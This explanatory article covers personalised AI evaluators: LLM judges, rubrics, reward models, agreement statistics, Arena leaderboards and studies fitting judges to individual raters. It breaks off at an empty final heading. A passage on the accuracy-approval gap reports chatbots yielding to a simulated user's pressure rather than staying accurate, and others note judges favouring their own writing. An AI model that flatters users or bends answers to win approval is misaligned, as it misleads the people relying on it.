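# Personalising AI evaluators to individual raters, and the risk of treating one person's taste as quality

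## What is a personalised AI evaluator?

A personalised AI evaluator is a system that grades the outputs of other AI systems as one particular person would. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to compare thousands of answers at a time. Paying people to read them all is slow and expensive, so developers hand much of the grading to another language model. Most such graders are designed to predict the pooled verdict that a crowd of people would reach on average or by majority. A personalised evaluator is designed to predict the verdict of a single rater, meaning a person whose judgments of AI outputs have been recorded, and it succeeds when it agrees with that person, even if everyone else disagrees.

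### Judges, rubrics and reward models

Researchers use the word judge for a language model that scores or compares outputs. A judge may need only written instructions. In a typical set from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reads a question and a response, reasons step by step, and gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This is absolute, or pointwise, scoring. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one.

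Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle. A brief answer says, in two sentences, to boil some diluted white vinegar in it, leave it for an hour, then rinse. A detailed answer takes six paragraphs and includes exact quantities, an explanation of limescale and a note on using citric acid instead. Three raters read both. Ines wants only the instructions, so she picks the brief answer, while Tom and Farah pick the detailed one.

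A rater who chooses between two answers doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. According to early work reviewed in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, matched human preferences in more than 80% of comparisons. But the same literature found that models judging pairs were sensitive to the order of the answers and favoured long answers and their own writing. Some tasks, such as marking a student's single solution, need an absolute score instead. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) puts educational feedback among the uses that depend on pointwise scores.

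A rubric, which is a list of criteria with defined levels and points for each, makes such scores less arbitrary. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol grade people's emails with the published scoring guide of the TOEFL English test, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The judge was not told whether it was grading a first or a final draft. A rubric for the kettle question might give one point each for naming a suitable acid, stating the quantity, giving a waiting time and telling the user to rinse. The brief answer would earn three points, because it gives no quantity, and the detailed answer would earn four.

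Researchers still disagree about whether rubrics or comparisons rank answers better. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, describes a test in which attorneys' pairwise choices recovered the intended quality order of the answers almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. The survey cautions that the test's designers had prompted a model to write answers at set quality levels, so every aspect of an answer got better or worse together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric can capture those differences.

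The other main kind of evaluator is the reward model. It writes no explanation. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which developers use to train a chatbot, to filter data or to pick the best of several drafts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe. The training data consist of pairs in which a person, or an automatic check, has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two answers' numbers, here a and b, into a probability:

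P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two answers with equal numbers each have a 50% chance of being preferred. Only the gap between the numbers matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model so that the chosen answers in the data are predicted as the likely winners.

Now feed the three kettle verdicts into such a model without the raters' names. The detailed answer won two times out of three, and the gap that yields a probability of two thirds is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The model ends up predicting a 67% chance that "a person" prefers the detailed answer. That describes the group correctly. It describes none of the three people, each of whom had a definite view. (A reward model can also store a learned representation of each rater's taste, which the standard recipe leaves out.)

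### Whose verdict counts

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, compared judges that differ only in what they get to read before scoring. Their rubric-only judge sees the rubric and the task. The aggregate judge also sees past scores from a mixture of raters, in their experiment always people other than the one whose score it had to predict. The personalised judge sees past scores from that one rater. Applied to the kettle, with scores out of 10 for the human raters, the targets would look like this:

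| Judge | Brief answer | Detailed answer | Pairwise verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-only (points out of 4) | 3 | 4 | Detailed |
| Aggregate (mean of the three raters) | 6.3 | 7.3 | Detailed |
| Personalised to Ines | 8 | 6 | Brief |
| Personalised to Tom | 5 | 7 | Detailed |
| Personalised to Farah | 6 | 9 | Detailed |

Tom and Farah agree on which answer is better but give different scores. Part of the difference is leniency, a tendency to mark everything higher or lower than other people do. A personalised judge has to learn a rater's leniency if it gives absolute scores, but can ignore it if it only picks winners. A rater may also decide that neither answer is better. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, keep "neutral" as a full option by first asking the model whether the rater has a preference and, if so, which answer the rater prefers.

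A judge can lean towards the majority even if nobody designed it as an aggregate judge. *SoK* reports a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed about an answer on a point that the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority reading. None reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible.

The term "personalised judge" is also used for a different task, deciding which answer suits a described person, such as "a busy person renting a first flat". That person need not exist, and the decision does not depend on anybody's recorded choice. When the task is to predict which answer Farah will choose, the right answer is the one she chose. If Farah fits the description exactly, a sensible judge of suitability would recommend the brief answer and be wrong about her, because she likes to know why limescale forms.

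Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish first-person evaluation, by the people for whom the output is meant, from third-person evaluation, by outsiders working from a description. They complained that research on personalised chatbots often relied on model judges reading a persona, with little checking against real users. Their own test shows that the two kinds of evaluation can differ widely. Crowd workers read profiles of real survey respondents and guessed which of two answers each had given. The majority of three workers was right in 63% of 300 cases and GPT-4 in 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Part of the reason is that profiles leave out relevant information. Knowing that somebody is a doctor, for example, is little help in guessing what they like to drink.

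People who read the same conversation can still disagree with the rater about which answer is better. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web, and had three experts judge 100 of the same comparisons. Leaving ties aside, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time. Unlike the voter, the experts had to guess what the question was for. So a judge that predicts a particular rater has to be tested against that rater's own verdicts, not a plausible description of the rater.

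### Measuring agreement

The share of cases in which two raters agree is easy to compute and easy to misread. Say Tom and Farah each judge ten pairs of brief and detailed answers. Tom picks the detailed answer eight times and Farah seven times. They both pick it on six pairs and both reject it on one, so they agree on seven out of ten. But two people who usually favour detail will often agree by luck. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would both pick the detailed answer 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time and both pick the brief one 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, or 62% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room they fill:

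κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Tom and Farah, kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a human checker agreed with a model judge on 93 of 100 cases. The judge had accepted half of the cases and rejected the other half, so chance agreement was 0.50 and kappa was 0.86.

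Kappa handles two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number, copes with missing scores and can count a large difference as worse than a small one. Its formula is one minus a ratio:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between the scores that different raters gave the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between scores regardless of which item they belong to. Alpha is negative when observed disagreement exceeds expected disagreement. Hirota and colleagues report an alpha of −0.28 for the technical validity of product ideas in materials chemistry, though only four experts covered that field, and 0.48 for market size in language technology.

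You can't tell from a low alpha what people disagree about. If Ines scored every answer two points lower than Tom but ranked the answers in the same order, alpha would still drop. Ties can also lower alpha. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters judged 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of only 0.47, but in most of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and another picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. Raters also contradict their own earlier verdicts, which limits how well any judge can match them.

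### How votes become a leaderboard

The Bradley-Terry formula can score whole models as well as single answers, and public preference rankings use it this way. The best known, Arena, began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes because they doubted that so many different people could be held to one grading standard. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking. By 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

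The software turns votes into a ranking by giving each model one number and adjusting all the numbers together until the formula's predicted win rates fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. A model that wins 60% of the time against strong opponents therefore gets a higher number than one that wins 60% of the time against weak opponents. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the list.

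Each score has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues rank a model by counting the models whose ranges lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping ranges can share a place. In a sample ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes from votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place alone with a score of 1124 and a range of 1118 to 1131, while the next model's range ended at 1114. The gap at the top had narrowed by early September 2026, when the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ± 4. On the conventional Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time.

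Arena filters and adjusts the votes it collects. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, added in September 2025, that drops voters with statistically anomalous patterns. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term to the formula to account for the effect. This correction is uncontroversial, since nobody would defend a preference for one side of the screen as a taste. It is harder to decide which unusual voters to exclude. Chiang and colleagues proposed to detect them by comparing a person's votes with everyone else's votes on the same models, but a test of that kind could exclude people with a steady minority taste along with those who click at random. Even if Ines's votes are kept, the leaderboard gives each model only one number, and her liking for short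 answers contributes only a few votes on the losing side.

### The central difficulty

A judge that matches a person perfectly also reproduces that person's errors. Suppose the detailed kettle answer recommends adding a splash of bleach to the vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas, and that Tom and Farah, pleased with the thoroughness, read past that line. Farah's personalised judge then scores full marks for agreement by preferring the dangerous answer. The aggregate judge makes the same mistake, because two raters outvoted one, and so does the rubric-only judge, because none of its four criteria covers safety. Personalisation makes the problem harder to spot, though, because Farah is entitled to prefer detail, and her agreement score is the same whether the judge has learned that preference or her habit of skimming. Real voters make similar mistakes. Miroyan and colleagues found that citations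 supporting a claim were associated with more votes for an answer (a coefficient of 0.285 in their Bradley-Terry fit), and that irrelevant citations were associated almost as strongly (0.273). However, voters in *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the text. People can also approve less of a more accurate chatbot over a whole conversation. When Naveed and Fain instructed a chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement, it gave accurate answers under pressure from a simulated user 82% of the time, against 60% without the instruction, but the people who talked with the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying.

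## Why fit a judge to one person instead of the average?

Averaging is a sensible default. People misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button, and the mean of many ratings cancels out much of the resulting error. A judge fitted to one person lacks that protection, so it makes sense only if that person's ratings contain useful information that the average loses.

### What averaging loses

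Suppose two therapists rate a chatbot's reply to a distressed user from 1 to 5. One gives it a 1 because it doesn't mention a crisis line, and the other gives it a 5 because it keeps the person talking. The mean is 3, the same as for a reply that both therapists find mediocre. A judge that learns from the means will therefore treat the two replies as equally good, which neither therapist believes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) tested whether pooled expert ratings can serve as ground truth in this field. It traced much of the experts' disagreement to principled differences that came with professional experience, and described the pooled labels as "arithmetic compromises".

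A majority vote can remove a minority's preferences almost completely, whereas a mean at least shifts when one person's score changes. Suppose 30% of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and everyone else always prefers the longer one. With one rater per pair, 30% of the labels favour the short answer. With a majority vote among three randomly drawn raters, 22% do, and with nine raters only 10%. Adding raters is the usual remedy for unreliable labels, but here it makes a perfectly consistent group harder to see. In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) call what such a group loses, compared with having a model aligned to its own preferences, "minority regret". In one of their examples, a request for five blue cocktails, one annotator preferred an answer that went straight to the recipes and another preferred one with a chatty introduction. Neither made a mistake, and research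 they cite attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets to plain error.

Averaging also discards the spread of the scores, which can be informative. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2025) studied 67 venture competitions with 2,650 startups. Startups that judges disagreed about more, measured by the standard deviation of their scores, later raised more funding, earned higher revenues and were more likely to have a successful exit. The link was strongest for startups with distinctive propositions. Gius reports that the data did not support the alternative explanation that judges simply disagree more about risky ventures.

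But none of this requires a judge for each person. An investor who wants to use disagreement needs several judges' scores, and imitating one judge would lose the spread just as averaging does. A developer worried about the 30% could keep every rating and predict the whole distribution, or fit one judge to each group of people with similar tastes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank mainly ask dataset builders to release each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only its annotators' mean scores and later added the individual ones.

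### One reader or one standard

The strongest reason to fit a judge to one person is that some outputs have only one reader. If Ines, who likes short answers, asks a chatbot to condense her notes before a meeting, only she will read the summary, so it doesn't matter that two thirds of the public would have liked more detail.

A rater's scores are an imperfect guide to what she wants, because she is sometimes careless. Suppose her settled opinion of an answer typically differs from the crowd's average by one point, while any single score she gives typically differs from her settled opinion by a point and a half. The crowd's average is then a better estimate of her opinion than her latest score. More generally, if τ² is the variance of people's settled opinions around the average and σ² is the variance of one person's scores around their own settled opinion, one of her scores is a better estimate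 than a large crowd's average only if σ² is smaller than τ². A personalised judge can do better than a single score because it learns from many of her scores, so some of her errors cancel out. But it needs enough scores for that, and the less people differ, the less there is to gain from collecting them.

Other tasks shouldn't have a personal target. A candidate in a language exam is entitled to the same mark whoever reads the essay, so a judge that reproduced one examiner's harshness would be unfair. Judgments about whether a medical dose is correct or whether code runs shouldn't depend on the rater either. A group can also need one decision where reasonable people disagree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, who otherwise argue for preserving disagreement, give the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling. They suggest keeping the dissent in the written reasoning, as courts do when they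 publish minority opinions.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a shared standard on checkable questions. It compares five language models' scores with human ratings of 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Each answer had three human ratings per criterion. The correlation between a model and a person averaged 0.42 on whether an answer met the verifiable requirements of its task, compared with 0.47 between two people. The model-human correlation was 88% of the correlation between people on this criterion, but only 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations, meaning invented claims.

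Hallucination doesn't fit neatly into either fact or taste. Whether a claim is invented usually has a correct answer, yet Mukherjee and colleagues class the criterion as subjective, and their raters' scores correlated at only 0.36. Raters can disagree even when there is a correct answer if they can't easily check it. Even simple logical questions can divide people over the meaning of a word. In an example that Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite, 100 people read that "technological advances generally come in waves" and were asked whether this implies that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these, 82 said yes, 17 were undecided and one saw a contradiction. The exam board can settle such a question by publishing a rule, which every judge should then follow. Fitting a judge to one of the 17 would only help someone who wants to know how that person reads the sentence.

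### How close generic judges already are to the average

A generic judge, one with no information about a particular rater, can resemble a group more closely than most of its members do. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied where an advertisement would fit in a chatbot's answer. They combined ten kinds of product with 31 places in the answers to seven prompts, on subjects from travel to coding. Thirty-six people in China rated all 310 combinations from 1 to 5, and language models rated the same combinations. The researchers compared the ratings using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the items and not on how high the scores are. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.66 with the human mean.

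To see whether 0.66 was good, Xu, Chen and colleagues compared each participant with the mean of the other 35. GPT-5 tracked the group mean better than 29 of the 36 participants did. They suggest this is because developers train modern models to reflect pooled human preferences, while one person's ratings also reflect personal quirks. However, GPT-5 tracked the group only about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen participants did. Larger human panels did clearly better, but averaging several model judges added little, perhaps because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

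This success is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would predict any one participant. If a judge captures nothing of what sets a rater apart from the group, its correlation with that rater should be roughly its correlation with the group multiplied by the rater's own correlation with the group. For a rater whose correlation with the group is 0.5, that gives 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33. For each of the 29 people whom GPT-5 beat, the expected figure is below 0.44. These are rough estimates, since the study did not report how well the judge matched individuals. But they show why a developer who validates a judge against a panel's average can't assume that it represents each member's judgments, especially those of unusual raters.

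A generic judge also does not always track the average rater. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that a model judge correlated at 0.575 with the mean of three human raters on an image-generation task, which had an external target to match. The correlations fell to 0.171 and 0.156 on two open-ended tasks, writing outreach messages and inventing acronyms. The human raters also agreed less with each other on those two tasks, so part of the drop comes from the tasks themselves. On the subjective criteria that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but models agreed much less with people. Combining several models' judgments can therefore produce preferences that no human group shares.

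Some reports that AI judges outperform people rest on an unfair comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AI judges of software writing, including GPT-4's scores for how well 400 commit messages (short notes that accompany a change to code) explained the reason for the change. Six people had rated each message. On the half of the messages they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the panel's median was 0.63 (measured by alpha), while the people's agreement with each other was only 0.40. But a median is easier to match than one person's score because it is less noisy. Comparing each person with the median of the other five raised the human figure to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

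In a fair comparison, the best judge from each original study scored below people overall across the three software tasks, though the gap on code readability could have been chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The advertising study already made the fair comparison, so the easier target can't explain its result. But unlike alpha, its measure ignores leniency. The study's raters were also a small, highly educated group making an unfamiliar kind of judgment 310 times in about 40 minutes. Other kinds of task could easily produce the opposite result.

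### Experts who score business ideas

The most direct comparison of aggregate and personalised judges, by Hirota and colleagues (described above), uses a dataset of business ideas called PBIG-DATA. An earlier Japanese paper with the same lead author, *PBIG-DATA* (広田 [Hirota], 谷口 and colleagues, 2026), describes how the dataset was built. Language models read patents and proposed products that could use the patented technology, such as a pillow that monitors the sleeper's posture and breathing. Experts then gave about 3,000 scores to some 300 ideas, with 12 experts scoring ideas in language technology, 11 in computer science and 4 in materials chemistry.

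The experts scored six dimensions. Specificity asks whether a reader can picture a concrete product. Technical experts also rated technical validity (could somebody build it with this patent?), innovativeness and competitive advantage, while business experts rated need and market size, separately for companies and consumers. All of them worked from written rubrics. For market size among companies, for instance, a 3 means that at least about 80% of companies would need the product. Even so, agreement between experts was mostly poor, as their alphas show:

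| Dimension | Language technology | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Need, companies | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Need, consumers | too few ratings | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Market size, companies | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
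| Market size, consumers | too few ratings | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Of the 22 values, 17 are below 0.1, including ten that are negative. Innovativeness has the most consistent agreement, although its rubric leaves room for personal answers. One level reads "a use case I hadn't thought of". Agreement is worst on technical validity, even though it sounds like a matter of fact. 広田 and colleagues suggest that agreement is harder there than on an overall impression because experts must examine many details of the patent and the idea.

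Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring procedure. For competitive advantage, experts answered two yes-or-no questions, whether the idea is hard to imitate and whether the patent is essential to it. An idea scores 1 if both answers are no, 2 if only the patent is essential, 3 if the idea is only hard to imitate, and 4 if both answers are yes. Two experts who disagree only about imitation are therefore two points apart on a four-point scale. The experts also skipped the later dimensions for ideas they had found vague or unworkable. The remaining ideas are more alike, which tends to lower alpha. This filtering can't explain all of the disagreement, however, because innovativeness went through the strictest filter and still had fairly high agreement.

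広田 and colleagues then asked four versions of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, to predict each expert's scores. They compared the rubric-only, aggregate and personalised judges, with up to eight scored examples in a prompt. On many combinations of model and dimension, the personalised judge agreed with its expert more than the other two did. But the models with 30 billion parameters or fewer sometimes did worse with the target expert's examples than with other people's. On several combinations all three judges had negative alphas, so even the best of them was a poor predictor. The researchers also discarded predictions where the model's reported confidence was below 80%, so the three judges may not have been compared on exactly the same ideas.

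In an example from Hirota and colleagues' later paper, an expert gave an idea about medical records a 2, and the aggregate judge gave it a 4. If the company relies on this expert to decide what to build, the aggregate judge would put forward an idea that the expert rates poorly. But we can't tell from the two scores why they differ. The expert may have seen a problem specific to medical records, or may just give a lot of 2s.

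### Are the experts consistent, or only strict?

広田 and colleagues conclude that each expert applies a consistent internal standard. They reason that an expert's past scores can improve predictions of that expert's other scores only if the scores follow a stable pattern. They are right that there must be a pattern, but it could be nothing more than leniency.

Suppose an expert scores five ideas 2, 2, 1, 2 and 3. Judge A scores them 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5, which matches the expert's order but is always two points too high. Judge B gives every idea a 2, the expert's usual score, regardless of its content. With squared differences, alpha is −0.29 for Judge A and 0.10 for Judge B. Judge B therefore appears to imitate the expert better, although only Judge A could help anyone choose between the ideas. A personalised judge that sees eight past scores can easily learn the expert's usual score, so a higher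 alpha doesn't prove that it has learned the expert's criteria.

The researchers offer a second piece of evidence, which they call indirect. For each pair of experts, they compared how similar the personalised judges' written reasons were with how well the two experts agreed. The correlation was 0.31, compared with almost zero for the other two kinds of judge. This fits the idea that like-minded experts share a way of reasoning, but it also fits leniency, because two generous experts will agree fairly often and the judges that imitate them will both write favourable reasons.

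Hirota and colleagues address part of this problem by comparing selections instead of scores, where an expert selects an idea by rating it highly relative to that expert's own median. In the example above, the expert's median is 2 and Judge A's is 4. Both rate only the fifth idea above their median, so their selections agree completely. Judge B rates no idea above its median, so it selects none. This method removes leniency from the comparison, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which ideas are above the median. The real experts agreed more on these coarse choices than on exact scores, so some of their apparent disagreement was about how to use the scale, and their choices were not just noise.

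The result also slightly weakens the case for personalised judges, since experts who would pick the same ideas don't each need a separate judge. Agreement between two experts also can't show whether their differences are stable. To test that, the same expert would have to score the same ideas again after a delay. Neither study collected repeat ratings, so it's unknown whether the expert who gave the medical-records idea a 2 would do so again a month later. The data therefore show that experts' scores differ a great deal, but not how much of the difference is τ², which a personalised judge should learn, and how much is σ², which it should ignore.

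## How does a judge learn one person's standard from descriptions and examples?

To judge answers as Ines would, a language model needs information about her, such as her preference for short answers. This information usually goes in the judge's prompt, and researchers have tried four kinds. A persona description identifies her as a 34-year-old nurse living in Lisbon. Her past verdicts show what she chose, and her reasons explain those choices in her own words. A personal rubric lists criteria that the judge can check one at a time, such as "gives the instructions before any background".

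### Descriptions of the person

Persona descriptions take little effort to obtain. Dong and colleagues tested them in 2024 on four datasets of real people. They gave GPT-4 a description of a person and two options, and compared its guess with what that person had chosen or written. They also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted 80 or more as confident.

| Dataset | Right, all cases | Right when confident | Right otherwise | Share confident |
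|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit (posts that reveal facts about their writers) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 46% |
| PRISM (choices between chatbot answers) | 73% | 90% | 70% | 12% |
| OpinionQA (answers to US opinion surveys) | 64% | 80% | 60% | 16% |
| Empathetic Conversations (reactions to news stories) | 59% | 4 out of 4 | 59% | 1% |

The high score on Personal Reddit has little to do with predicting taste. If the description mentions that somebody enjoys the outdoors, and the options are "I love hiking" and "I prefer watching movies indoors", the judge only has to match an option to the description. On the other three datasets the description rarely contains the answer, a problem that Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity. The news stories were also hard because they were so grim that most people reacted in much the same way, whatever their age or personality.

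Filtering by stated confidence raised GPT-4's accuracy on the survey questions from 64% to 80%, but left 84% of them unanswered. Filtering did not help GPT-3.5, which labelled its answers as confident on 97% of the questions and was right on 57% of those, slightly less often than on the rest.

It's also doubtful how much of GPT-4's accuracy on its confident answers came from knowing the person. Dong and colleagues repeated the test after deleting everything from the profiles except religion. On the survey questions, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 63% to 59%, and its confident answers fell from 480 to 10, as one would hope. On PRISM, overall accuracy stayed at 73%. GPT-4 was still confident in 92 cases, down from 120, and was right in 88% of those 92. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two chatbot answers was often so much better that anyone would have chosen it. A confidence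 filter keeps such pairs and drops many of the contested ones, where a personalised judge would be most useful.

### Past verdicts

A rater's earlier choices are more closely related to her next choice than her job or religion is. A developer can include a few of them in the prompt and ask the model to continue the pattern. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model unchanged. The PERSONAJUDGE study by He and colleagues tested it on 32 professional annotators, who made 4,200 judgments in total.

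The raters compared pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset released by Anthropic. In one task they chose the more helpful reply, and in the other the more harmless one. They could also choose "neutral" in both tasks. Each task had 21 raters, ten of whom did both, and each rater judged 100 pairs per task. He and colleagues set aside 40 of the 100 as a pool of examples for the judge and tested it on the other 60.

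The judge first decides whether the rater has a preference between two replies, using examples that show only whether she had a preference. If it decides she does, it then decides which reply she prefers, using examples only from pairs on which she picked a side. In both steps, He and colleagues balanced the examples as far as they could, with half neutral and half not in the first step, and half for each side in the second.

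For each task, the experiment tested 64 combinations of example count, example type and judge model. The judge received one, two, four or eight examples. These contained verdicts alone, verdicts with interface data, verdicts with the rater's reasons, or all three. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier. All four date from 2024 or 2025 and are now old, so current models may do better.

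With three possible verdicts, random guessing is right a third of the time. Without examples, the same models matched the rater's verdict 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Averaged over all 64 combinations, the examples raised these rates to 48.0% and 51.0%, gains of 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

The best gain was much larger than the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given eight examples with reasons, rose 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. The average understates what the method can do, because anyone collecting data for a personalised judge would use the best settings. But the top result out of 64 is usually partly luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 combinations were significantly better than the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness.

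More examples improved accuracy, but only up to a point. On harmlessness, average accuracy rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four, then hardly changed with eight. On helpfulness, it rose from 49.1% to 51.9% and then stopped improving.

Agreement also varied widely between raters, which the averages don't show. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with one rater only 18% of the time without examples, but 63% of the time on average with them. For another rater, examples lowered its agreement from 60% to 49%. The initial agreement with the first rater was probably so low because that rater chose "neutral" very often, which the models almost never do without examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 2% of the harmlessness pairs neutral without examples and only 16% with them, while the human raters called 44% neutral.

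### Reasons and mouse movements

A verdict alone can fit many standards. If Ines picks the brief answer about descaling a kettle, she may like brevity, trust vinegar more than citric acid, or dislike chemistry. If she adds "I only wanted to know what to do", the judge can infer her standard with much less guesswork.

To collect reasons, He and colleagues had each rater watch a replay of her own session and explain how she had understood the conversation, compared the replies and reached her verdict. The replay also drew on a log of the time and screen position of every click, scroll and mouse movement. The researchers hoped this log would show what a rater had looked at and for how long.

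| What the judge saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface data | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts, interface data and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Giving the judge reasons as well as verdicts improved its results by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. Interface data made the judge worse whether or not it also had the reasons. He and colleagues suggest that the link between a mouse movement and an opinion is too indirect and varies too much from person to person. They gave the model raw event logs, so a short summary, such as how long the rater spent on each reply, might still be useful.

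Collecting the interface data took no extra time, since the software recorded it while the raters worked. A verdict took just under a minute, and talking through the reasons took another four and a half to five minutes, so eight examples with reasons take a rater about three quarters of an hour. She could have judged nearly 50 pairs in that time without explaining them, but adding those verdicts to the prompt would probably not have helped much, given that accuracy levelled off after four examples. Reasons given afterwards can also be wrong. A rater who picked a reply on impulse may come up with a respectable explanation when she watches the replay, and the judge will then learn that explanation instead of the real reason for her choice.

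### What the judge learned about the rater

Examples can improve a judge without teaching it anything about the rater, for instance by showing it what the task looks like and that "neutral" is a normal answer. To distinguish this kind of improvement from real knowledge of the rater, He and colleagues ran three checks.

The first test replaced the rater's examples with another rater's and kept everything else the same. With the right rater's examples, the judge scored 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% with someone else's. Both differences were statistically significant. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but it grew to four points with eight. On helpfulness, it was about four points however many examples were used. Other people's examples were no better than none. These results are the study's best evidence that the judge learned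 something about the individual rater.

The second check covered only the judgments in which a rater disagreed with the majority verdict of the three people who had judged the pair. These made up 20% of the harmlessness judgments and 23% of the helpfulness ones. He et al. treat this as the decisive test of whether a judge has captured an individual's standard. A judge that always predicts the majority verdict gets all of these judgments wrong by definition. PERSONAJUDGE got 37% right for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, while choosing at random among three verdicts would get 33%.

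They also found that the judge departed from the majority more often when the rater did, by 12 points on harmlessness and 15 on helpfulness, and that its departures usually went in the rater's direction. This may not reflect knowledge of the rater, because the pairs that divide people are also the ones on which any judge is likely to depart from the majority. Suppose two raters call a pair neutral and Farah slightly prefers the first reply. A judge with no information about Farah may also prefer the first reply because it is slightly better. The comparison with another rater's examples avoids this problem because both judges evaluate the same pairs.

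The third and hardest check compared PERSONAJUDGE with a crude predictor that ignores the replies and always guesses the rater's most common verdict. The crude predictor was right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. PERSONAJUDGE's average was 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. So on average, reading the two replies and the rater's examples was not clearly better than knowing only her most common verdict. The best combination beat the crude predictor by eight or nine points, but He and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

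The design of the prompt may be partly to blame. Half of the examples in the first step are neutral wherever possible, so they don't show the judge whether a rater calls most pairs neutral or seldom does. The crude predictor has this information. Stating in the prompt how often the rater chooses "neutral" might improve the judge's performance with almost no extra effort.

The habit of choosing "neutral" seems to belong to the person. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose it on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). How well the judge imitated a person on one task was only weakly correlated with how well it did on the other (0.18). The judge was also worse at imitating raters who often disagreed with the other annotators, who are the people an aggregate judge serves worst. Some of the remaining error must come from raters who would not repeat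 their own verdicts, but nobody in the study judged the same pair twice.

### Training on a rater's explanations

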